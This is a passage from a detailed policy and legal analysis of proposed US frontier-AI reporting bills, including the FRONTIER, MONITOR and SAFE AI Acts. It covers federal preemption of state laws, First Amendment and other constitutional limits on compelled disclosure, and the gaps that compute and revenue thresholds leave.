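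The very large developers would also need a licensed "independent verification organisation". This body would judge whether the framework was good enough, which the auditor doesn't have to do. It would send its findings to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't soften them first. If a company received an assessment on 1 March, the steps would be:

1. By 15 March the company tells the verifier how it will fix any problems.
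2. Within a week of receiving that answer, and so by 22 March at the latest, the verifier gives its opinion on whether the fixes are adequate.
3. By 31 March the company sends the Under Secretary the main findings and the verifier's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the assessment.

The bill sets a strange standard for the verifier, treating a developer's precautions as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to produce $200 billion in benefits but has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. Many people would refuse that bet, particularly if the benefits went mostly to others.

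The bill is weaker than California's law in some respects. It bans false statements only in model reports, and only when the developer knows they are inaccurate, whereas California's ban also covers blog posts and interviews. The bill expressly exempts verifiers' assessments from the federal public-records law but not incident reports, for which a company would have to rely on that law's general exemptions. It gives verifiers broad immunity from lawsuits but gives developers no safe harbour for what they report.

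The bill would let any member of the public, including employees, submit incident reports, but it wouldn't protect employees from being fired for doing so. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations of the Act itself.

Trahan has since revised the bill. On 19 November she released a summary of the new version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The new version still relies on independent verifiers and, as Hashim and colleagues note, sets no binding federal safety standards. The most important change is that it would leave stronger state laws in force. Obernolte has not formally joined the new bill, although Trahan says the two are still talking.

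### Stricter and narrower proposals

Two proposals from the week of 30 November go well beyond reporting. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Independent verifiers would examine the models, as under the FRONTIER Act. A developer that withheld a test result might then be unable to release the model, which would probably worry it more than a fine. But licensing would also give officials the power that critics of the administration's informal approvals fear, so the rules for refusing a licence would be very important.

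The SAFE AI Act would rely less on what companies choose to report. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released it as a discussion draft. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills.

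| Who reports | What | To whom | How fast | Penalty or consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act, July text:** every frontier developer | Model report | The public | At or before release | Up to $1 million a day |
| Every frontier developer | Critical safety incident | Under Secretary | 72 hours, or 24 hours to law enforcement if lives are at imminent risk | Up to $1 million a day |
| Large developers | Safety framework and yearly audit | The public, with copies to officials | First due a year after enactment | Up to $1 million a day |
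| Large developers | Internal-use summary | Under Secretary | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | Up to $1 million a day |
| Large developers | Registration | Under Secretary | Every year | $10,000 a day |
| Very large developers, through a verifier | Assessment of whether precautions are adequate | Under Secretary, with a redacted copy for the public | At least every six months | Up to $1 million a day |
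| **MONITOR Act:** developers of advanced models | Evidence for approval, checked by a verifier | Commerce Department | Before release | No release without approval |
| **SAFE AI Act draft:** AI companies | Access for government evaluators | Commerce Department | Before internal or external use | Commerce secretary can block release |

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has proposed a much narrower bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, with a seven-day notice period. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) says the bill, introduced on 25 June, would make frontier developers report their models' dangerous capabilities. Developers can report a capability before it causes harm, so seven days may be soon enough, but it would be too slow for a hack in progress. Moran's sponsorship matters because his party's president has resisted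 regulation. He has since argued in an op-ed that Republicans should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast.

Anthropic, the company that has called most clearly for a mandate, also drafted a bill. It circulated the draft confidentially in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

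An older proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would make the government do the testing. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy before selling them. The department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it knows a good deal about one of the dangers. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were still pressing for a vote on AI legislation in September 2026.

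### Reporting on automated AI research

Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed that developers disclose every quarter how far they have automated AI research. A company whose models do most of its research might improve them much faster than outsiders expect, and its staff might check less of the work. Incident reports wouldn't reveal this automation, because automating research isn't itself an incident.

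Choosing what to count is difficult. A company could report that AI writes 95 per cent of its code while people still choose every experiment, and a company with a lower figure could let its models choose the experiments too. A useful disclosure would therefore cover several measures, such as how much computing power AI agents use for research and what share of their decisions a person reviews. Developers have some reason to keep these figures from rivals, so a confidential filing would be easier to obtain than a public one. Congress could add these measures to the quarterly internal-use summaries in the FRONTIER Act.

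The SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set bounds and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Officials could not enforce those limits without knowing how much of the companies' research AI was doing.

### How preemption became a bargain

Supporters of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, at first offered almost nothing in exchange. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws about AI. According to a commentary by LawAI, a legal think tank, the moratorium would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium that July.

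President Trump tried again that November, declaring that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Congress didn't pass one, and in December he signed an executive order on a national AI policy.

The executive order can't repeal state laws, but it directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold federal funds from states that kept them. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the administration also put direct political pressure on Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah. This pressure may have discouraged some states, but New York and Illinois still enacted their laws.

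On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft. It combined federal duties for frontier developers with a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and Trahan wanted more oversight of AI, so each accepted something they would not have proposed alone. LawAI called the draft a true bipartisan compromise but opposed it, saying that a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

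In July the sponsors moved partway towards that. The FRONTIER Act would preempt state rules for AI developers on only three subjects: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, control their own purchases of AI and enforce general laws. Their attorneys general could also sue to enforce the federal duties and receive the federal reports, which would give every state access to information that only three states now collect.

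Some groups that favour regulation welcomed the change. AVERI, which promotes AI auditing, praised the narrower preemption, and Encode called the new bill "meaningfully better" than the June draft, according to Capitol Releases. Encode said this even though it had sponsored SB 53, whose main duties the bill would displace.

The July bill would also bar federal officials, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through an emergency order from the commerce secretary. The company could demand a hearing and later challenge the order in court. After the government forced Anthropic's models off the market with 90 minutes' notice in June, other developers might value these protections nearly as much as relief from state law.

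By December, supporters of a federal duty were now asking for it without offering preemption in return. None of the three main bills would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

### One national rule or state experiment

Trump and Obernolte argue that fifty sets of rules would burden companies and slow innovation. Some Democrats agree, including Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor of the July bill. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Obernolte's office, Peters praised the bill's uniform standards as an alternative to a patchwork of state rules. In March 2025, OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state AI laws and offered to cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in return.

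The patchwork argument is weaker for risk reports than for AI law in general, because the three state laws are very similar and apply mainly to companies that can easily afford lawyers. Uniformity would matter more if a dozen states defined an incident in conflicting ways, or if one state required a company to publish information that another required it to keep secret. A single federal recipient for reports would also help in an emergency, because a company trying to stop an attack would have to fill in only one form instead of three.

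Americans for Responsible Innovation opposes preempting state safeguards. The main argument for letting states keep legislating is that they have been improving on each other's laws. The July bill adopted New York's shorter incident deadline, and its section on yearly audits closely follows the Illinois law. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, Congress would have had no state reporting laws to copy.

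So far, the states have produced mostly ideas and few results. Nobody can yet show that New York's 72-hour reporting deadline will work better than California's 15-day one.

The two sides could compromise on a federal floor, a minimum that states may exceed, as the new bills propose. A floor would cover the whole country, but it wouldn't give companies a single rule to follow. The July bill instead sets a ceiling on its three subjects, and its wording shows how much can go wrong with a ceiling.

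- **Timing.** Preemption would begin as soon as the bill became law, but the federal duties would begin later. If the president signed it on 1 January 2027, states would lose their incident-reporting powers that day. The Under Secretary would have until 30 June to set up a federal reporting channel, and large developers would have until January 2028 to publish frameworks.
- **Duration.** The June draft would have preempted state laws for three years, but the July bill has no end date. If a later administration neglected the federal duties, states could sue under the federal law but couldn't write stronger rules of their own.
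- **Scope.** The bill bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations". The sponsors meant to displace existing laws too, but a state could argue that a duty already in force isn't new. California's protections for employees might survive as well, because the bill preempts rules about disclosures by developers, not by their staff.
- **Court rulings.** The bill doesn't provide for state laws to revive if a court strikes down the federal duties. Companies could then end up with the preemption and no reporting duty.

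Better drafting could fix all of these problems. Congress could delay preemption until the federal duties begin, end it if they lapse, and let it expire after a few years so that legislators have to review the results. Preemption with those limits would be reasonable in exchange for a federal duty stronger than the state laws it replaced. The July bill would be stronger on incidents, because it covers more of them and imposes larger fines, but not on false statements.

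### The prospects for a federal law

Eleven AI bills cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That same week, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was little consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 dies, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again.

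Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings and subpoenas once Democrats take control of Congress in January. Democratic control should also help Trahan and Schiff get their bills considered. But most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto what passes, so a reporting law will still need Republican support. Jung, of the think tank TechFreedom, argued in June that preemption could not pass without a bipartisan compromise. A federal reporting duty now needs one too, and Republicans may again ask for preemption in exchange.

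Even if Congress agreed on a bill quickly, reports would take time to arrive. The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would begin only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028.

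## Constitutional limits on compelled reporting

A reporting duty can violate a developer's constitutional rights even if Congress, the president or the state legislature that imposed it has the power to impose reporting duties in general. A developer can argue that the duty forces it to speak, takes its trade secrets or subjects it to unreasonable searches. It can also argue that a state's duty interferes with trade between states. The free-speech argument is the biggest threat to reporting laws. A duty to publish measured facts about a company's own model will probably survive it, but a duty to publish a forecast of catastrophe may not.

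### Why a duty to report is a free-speech question

The First Amendment protects the choice not to speak, for companies as well as people. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina requirement that professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached the charities. The Court did so even though the disclosure was factual, because making people say something they would otherwise leave out changes the content of their speech.

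Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out the three tests that judges apply to such laws:

- Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Laws rarely survive.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech such as advertising, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
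- Under the *Zauderer* test, the government may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures that reasonably relate to a substantial interest and don't burden the company unduly. Most laws survive.

Much of the argument in court is therefore about which test applies.

### How courts narrowed the lenient test

Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees. Ohio disciplined him for not adding that they might still owe court costs. In 1985 the Supreme Court upheld the discipline because the missing fact concerned the terms of his own service and disclosing it would have kept clients from being misled.

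The Court narrowed this test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion is a controversial topic. But it said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

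The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had already gone further in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015). A federal rule required companies to investigate whether their products contained minerals that financed armed groups in the Congo. A company that couldn't rule this out had to state, in its filing and on its website, that the products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The judges held, two to one, that *Zauderer* covers only advertising and labels at the point of sale. They also thought the phrase made companies accept moral blame for a war. They struck down the compelled phrase but left in place the duties to investigate and to file a report.

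In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked part of a state law on social media. That part required companies to report to the state whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation, and what they did about each. The court applied strict scrutiny because the law made companies take positions on intensely debated subjects. As Sokhansanj and Arnold note, the court suggested that a state could still require a company to disclose its existing policies.

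A scientific dispute alone can make a compelled disclosure controversial. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit upheld a required warning about mobile phone radiation, finding that it didn't make shops take sides in a heated political argument. But courts later struck down cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagreed about the danger. Researchers disagree at least as much about whether an AI model could escape human control.

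Courts in other regions are more willing to uphold disclosure requirements. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, relied on *Zauderer* in 2009 to uphold a rule requiring calorie counts on restaurant menus. New York's RAISE Act could therefore be easier to defend than California's SB 53, although the two laws are nearly identical.

### Measured emissions and predicted risks

The closest precedent for AI risk reports comes from climate law. On 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate disclosure statutes in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) called the ruling a partial victory for business groups.

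California's SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The Ninth Circuit let the state require figures for emissions from a company's own operations and from the energy it buys. These were facts about the company's operations that investors could use much as shoppers use a product warning. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the judges applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether the lenient test was available. They credited studies finding that mandatory reporting had cut emissions by about 7 to 8 per cent.

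The court treated emissions from suppliers and customers differently. Because other companies control those emissions, it held that reporting them wasn't commercial speech and that the requirement probably failed strict scrutiny. A company would have had to collect figures from its suppliers or estimate them from industry averages.

The other statute, SB 261, required companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change. The court found the whole law probably unconstitutional. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and say how climate change should influence their plans. The judges saw these disclosures as value-laden opinions on a contested political subject,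 which companies had to give within a framework the state prescribed.

The decision is preliminary, and one of the three judges partly dissented. The full Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court could still review it, but until one of them overturns it, other Ninth Circuit panels have to follow it.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

One of those panels is considering the first big test of an AI transparency law. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train a generative AI system. The summary must cover twelve topics, such as where the data came from and whether it includes personal information. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs, according to LawAI. xAI sued over the law on 29 December 2025.

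Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AB 2013 on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the order. Bernal held that the law probably regulates commercial speech, because the training data summaries it requires help people choose between models. xAI argued that the state really wanted to influence its models' output, citing a remark about biased data. Bernal answered that the remark came from a group supporting the bill and that nothing in the statute reflected it.

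But Bernal declined to apply *Zauderer*, because the Supreme Court has mostly kept it to misleading advertising. He applied intermediate scrutiny and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, since evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that the state asked for more than it needed. He also rejected xAI's claim that the law was too vague to obey. Even if "high-level summary" is unclear on its own, the law follows it with a precise list of what the summary must include.

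xAI appealed and argued its case on 18 November. The Ninth Circuit had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. California calls the summaries "classic commercial speech" in its brief, as reported in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speakers against the government, has filed a brief on the state's side.

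Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could also endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Two advocates who support California told Transformer that xAI would probably lose. The climate decision, which came nine days before the argument, makes a loss more likely because what data a company trains on is a fact about its own operations. The speech and trade-secret claims in xAI's motion concern only how the law applies to xAI, so a narrow win would excuse only that company, though others could cite the court's reasoning.

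xAI opened a second case on 9 April 2026, against Colorado's AI Act, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *xAI Takes AI Transparency Fight to 9th Circuit*. The federal government may also take the developers' side. President Trump's December 2025 order told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might compel AI companies to report information in violation of the First Amendment.

### A test result, a risk estimate and a definition

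A single model report can contain statements that courts would treat very differently.

A law might require a developer to publish that its model, with safeguards removed, solved 37 of 100 problems in a virology test. That score is a measured fact about the company's own product, comparable to a measurement of its own emissions. Publishing it doesn't require the developer to express an opinion, as the law in *X Corp.* did, or to accept moral blame, as the rule in the conflict-minerals case did. The D.C. Circuit would still refuse to apply *Zauderer*, because a model report isn't an advertisement or a label, but the duty should survive intermediate scrutiny. The developer's best objection, that the score is useless to customers since nobody can buy the version without safeguards, is weak because safeguards can fail and thieves can steal model weights.

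Now suppose the law makes the developer publish its estimate that the model has a 2 per cent chance of contributing to a catastrophe within a year. This requirement looks much more like SB 261. The estimate is a prediction on a contested subject, so it isn't purely factual and *Zauderer* doesn't cover it. In the Ninth Circuit, a developer would have a good chance of persuading the court to apply strict scrutiny.

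California could answer that SB 53 asks a large developer to summarise the assessments it has made, not to provide a number, and that it is a fact that the company reached a certain conclusion. But the company made those assessments under a safety framework that the same statute required it to write. California could also argue that the danger comes from the developer's own product, whereas a company writing about climate risk must predict legislation, court rulings and the weather.

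Even under strict scrutiny, California would have a better case than it had on climate. Preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest. The climate judges thought the state could have encouraged voluntary disclosure instead, but on AI the state can point to several years of patchy voluntary reports. The state can't easily make its own estimates either, because it has no access to unreleased models. The climate judges also suggested regulating emissions directly. For AI, the equivalent would be a ban on releasing dangerous models, which most developers would dislike much more than a reporting requirement.

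A company's statement of how it defines catastrophic risk is the hardest disclosure to classify. SB 53 supplies its own definition, which includes a model evading its developer's control, and requires each large developer to state the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose such a risk. A developer that considers loss of control unrealistic could compare this requirement to the one in *X Corp.*, where companies had to say how they defined hate speech. It might also cite the conflict-minerals case to object to describing its product in the government's terms.

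The comparison with *X Corp.* is imperfect, because the law in that case concerned how companies judge other people's speech. A threshold for help with nerve agents is closer to an engineering specification. If a developer already has a threshold, the state is requiring it to disclose an existing policy, which the *X Corp.* panel seemed willing to allow. If the developer has no threshold, the state is making it take a position. A law limited to existing policies would be easier to defend in court, but it would reward companies for having no policy.

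### Reports that only the government reads

Requiring a company to report confidentially to a regulator seems less intrusive than requiring it to address the public. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an investment manager objected to disclosing its holdings to the securities regulator. The D.C. Circuit saw little threat to free speech when the agency was the only audience.

The Ninth Circuit was less accommodating in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), which concerned another California law. That law required online businesses to write reports on the risks their products posed to children and give them to the attorney general on request. Although the reports were confidential, the court applied strict scrutiny because businesses had to give opinions about harmful content.

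Keeping reports confidential can weaken the state's defense of a reporting requirement. Judge Bernal treated the training-data summaries as commercial speech because customers could use them, and the climate judges reasoned similarly about investors. But an internal-use summary goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services, so the state would have to argue that a regulator's routine need for facts about dangerous products justifies the requirement. Many ordinary reporting duties, such as reporting workplace injuries, depend on the same argument, so a court would probably hesitate to reject it.

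Officials also need to use the reports they collect. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court stopped California from requiring charities to confidentially disclose their major donors to the attorney general. The state had rarely used the forms in investigations and had accidentally put almost 2,000 of them online. The ruling protected donors from harassment, a concern that a company's test results don't raise, but a developer could still cite it against a state that collected sensitive reports and didn't read them.

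### Trade secrets and the promise of confidentiality

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and a trade secret can be property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency safety data in order to sell pesticides. The agency could publish the data and use them to judge competitors' applications.

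The Supreme Court's ruling depended on whether the law guaranteed confidentiality when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Between October 1972 and September 1978, the statute guaranteed it for material that companies marked as trade secrets. Monsanto had relied on that guarantee, so breaking it could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted before or after that period, when there was no such guarantee. Even for the protected data, it could seek compensation but could not stop the programme.

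A promise of confidentiality therefore gets officials franker reports but makes it expensive to publish them later. If California published an internal-use summary next year that contained a developer's secret training method, the developer could say that the state had broken its promise. A legislature could warn companies that it would publish future reports, but the warning might not defeat a company's legal challenge. In 2002 the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law under which the state could publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. In 2015 the Supreme Court said that permission to sell an ordinary product is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property in return.

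These cases protect information about how a product is made much better than they protect unfavorable findings about it. Information is a trade secret only if it has value because competitors don't know it. A rival could copy a training method but would learn little technically from knowing that a model failed a safety test. The developer may lose customers over the test result, but that alone doesn't make the result a trade secret.

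LawAI describes some provisions as a "safety valve" against takings claims, and SB 53's permission to redact trade secrets should work as one. AB 2013 also lowers the risk of such claims by requiring only summaries. Judge Bernal accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) notes that he found xAI's claims too general and abstract. xAI could try again with particular datasets, though it would have to describe to a court what it wants to keep secret.

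### Searches, records and inspections

The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches but rarely prevents the government from requiring written reports. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission demand reports from companies if it had authority to ask, the demand was reasonably definite and the information was relevant. In 1974 the Court upheld rules that made banks keep records and report large cash transactions. A company can't refuse to report because the report would incriminate it, since the privilege against self-incrimination protects only individuals.

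Officials have less freedom to inspect a company's files. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest registers and show them to the police on demand. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down only the second requirement, because a hotel that refused risked arrest without first getting a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. SB 53's rule that developers keep unredacted documents for five years is therefore safe, but an official who wants to see them will probably need a subpoena.

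Inspections of private premises usually require a warrant, though safety inspectors can get one without evidence of a crime. The Supreme Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, but in *Patel* it counted only four: alcohol, firearms, mining and car scrapyards. It is not clear that frontier AI would qualify. The SAFE AI Act's plan to put government evaluators inside companies would therefore raise a much more serious Fourth Amendment question than any of the three state laws. Congress could reduce the constitutional risk by limiting what the evaluators may examine and letting companies challenge a demand in court before complying.

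### State laws that affect the whole country

Because the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, courts have long held that states may not favour their own businesses or burden trade excessively. This limit applies only to states and is separate from the question of whether a federal statute has displaced state law.

In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), farmers challenged a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens. California imports nearly all its pork, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. The Supreme Court let the ban stand. It rejected the farmers' argument that a state law is almost always invalid if its main practical effect is to control business in other states, but the justices disagreed about how to weigh local benefits against burdens on trade.

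SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to local and outside developers alike, and writing a report costs much less than rebuilding a pig farm. Foley & Lardner's *Ninth Circuit Stays Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* reports that a judge dismissed a similar Commerce Clause claim against California's climate laws. A state would have a weaker case if it demanded reports on a model that a company used only in Texas, especially if the company sold nothing in the state demanding them. The RAISE Act avoids most of this problem because it covers only models with some connection to New York.

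### Drafting a duty that survives

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements, tie the disclosure to the product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. A statute could therefore require a developer to publish which dangerous capabilities it tested for, the scores, the number of attempts and which safeguards were on. It could also let the developer say, in its own words, that it considers a risk negligible and hasn't tested for it. That answer would be unsatisfying, but readers would at least know the risk was untested.

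A law limited to facts leaves out judgements that officials need. An official who reads that a model solved 37 of 100 virology problems still needs to know whether that score is alarming, and the developer's own scientists are often the best people to ask. One solution is to publish the scores and put the developer's judgement in a confidential filing. Another is to have government scientists interpret the scores and publish their own conclusions, so that the company doesn't have to state an opinion. In *Riley*, the Supreme Court suggested something similar, noting that North Carolina could itself publish the financial forms that fundraisers filed. But a law can still fail when the state publishes the reports, as the law in *X Corp.* did because it required companies to give opinions.

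Legislators should also collect evidence before they vote. California won the argument over making companies report their own emissions partly because studies showed that reporting had reduced them. It lost an argument about misleading green advertising because it hadn't shown that companies routinely misled people. For AI, the legislative record could include cases in which a customer, an investor or an emergency planner needed a test result and couldn't get it. Sponsors should be careful what they say on the record, because a remark about correcting models' politics would help a developer argue that the state wants to control what models say.

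Finally, each duty should work without the others, and the statute should include a clause that keeps the rest in force if a court strikes one down. The Ninth Circuit allowed California's emissions reporting requirement but rejected its supply-chain reporting requirement. WilmerHale warns that California could still lose the emissions requirement, because a lower court must now decide whether it can stand alone.

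## Developers and models that a mandate does not reach

Even if a reporting requirement survives every constitutional challenge, it protects a candid developer only from rivals that must also report. Some companies and models fall outside the requirement because they are below a threshold, some because nobody outside the company uses the model yet, and others because the developer is abroad.

### What each threshold misses

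Any threshold is a compromise. Bommasani and colleagues point out that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold divides companies into those with a duty and those without. Legislators have mainly based thresholds on training computation and revenue, and some would prefer research spending.

A revenue test spares start-ups and is easy to check, but it measures only a company's sales. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised $7 billion by August 2026. That month, *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) reported that the company might soon unveil its first product. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that Nvidia had taken a substantial stake in the company and that the company expected to have ten times as much computing power within 12 months.

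Suppose a company with no revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and lets only its own researchers use it. Under California law, the company is a frontier developer but not a large one, because its revenue is too low. An investor's revenue would count only if the investor controlled the company. The company doesn't have to write a safety framework or send internal-use summaries, and it doesn't have to write a model report because it has released nothing. It must report a critical safety incident, but the state can't fine it for failing to.

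A spending test could cover a company before it sold anything. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) offers sample wording that covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

The computation test has a different gap. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released V4-Pro in April 2026. According to *DeepSeek V4 falls behind competitors open and closed models* (2026), the model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token, so P in the formula for training computation is 49 billion. To reach California's threshold, DeepSeek would have needed this many tokens:

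D = 10^26 ÷ (6 × 49 × 10^9) ≈ 3.4 × 10^14

V4-Pro would have needed 340 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, about 22 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1, so it is almost certainly below it. It would have crossed the European threshold at 34 trillion.

Yet V4-Pro was close to the best American models of the time on some tests. Trilogy AI's *The Gap Closes Again* reports that it scored 93.5 on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, compared with 91.7 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 88.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models have since overtaken all three. Coding scores don't measure whether a model could help make a pathogen, and Californian officials would have no report to consult about that risk.

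A $1 billion spending test might miss DeepSeek too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing in one year than two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. A threshold low enough to cover companies like these would also cover many smaller American ones.

### Staying below the line

A developer can also deliberately stay below a computation threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using more computation when the model answers. None of the laws the paper surveys has a threshold for computation used when a model answers.

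Another technique is distillation, or training a small model to imitate a larger one. The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests a good reason for this, which is that naming one technique would miss small, powerful models made in other ways.

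Older technology laws have failed in this way. An Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) article on badly chosen legal definitions describes a 1992 US law that made manufacturers of digital music recorders pay royalties. Congress expected people to record on digital tape, and the law's definition left out recordings stored on computer hard drives. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court held that the law didn't apply because the player copied its music from a computer.

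A fixed threshold can also cover too many models as time passes. Epoch AI projects that more than 200 models will have passed 10^26 operations by the start of 2030, and many of them will be well behind the frontier by then. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, therefore wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation write and regularly update a definition based on capabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) offers a capability-based definition, which covers models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests.

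A capability test can't trigger duties during training, because nobody knows the result until the developer has trained the model. It could also reward a developer for not looking for dangerous abilities. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends computation as the best available tool for limiting the burden of regulation.

The EU's combination seems better than either test alone because a computation threshold lets most developers know in advance whether they are covered, and officials can add a dangerous model that falls below it. California considered a weaker provision in a draft of SB 53, which, according to CSIS, would have had the attorney general propose legislation if smaller developers came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk. The final text, which AGORA reproduces, says only that models from smaller companies may pose such a risk in future and that "additional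 legislation may be needed at that time".

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan think the law should apply to the company, whatever models it makes. They argue that training computation is an increasingly poor measure of danger because developers now combine several models, give them tools and let them think for longer. Dozens of small models working together could be as dangerous as one large one, even if none of them crosses a computation threshold.

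They also doubt that anyone can define training computation clearly for long. A definition would have to settle whether to count a run that failed and restarted, or the computation a model uses if it keeps learning after release. If one model discovers a much more efficient design, lawmakers would also have to decide whether the law covers a model that the company builds from that design with little computation. States could decide these questions differently, so the same model might be covered in one state and exempt in another.

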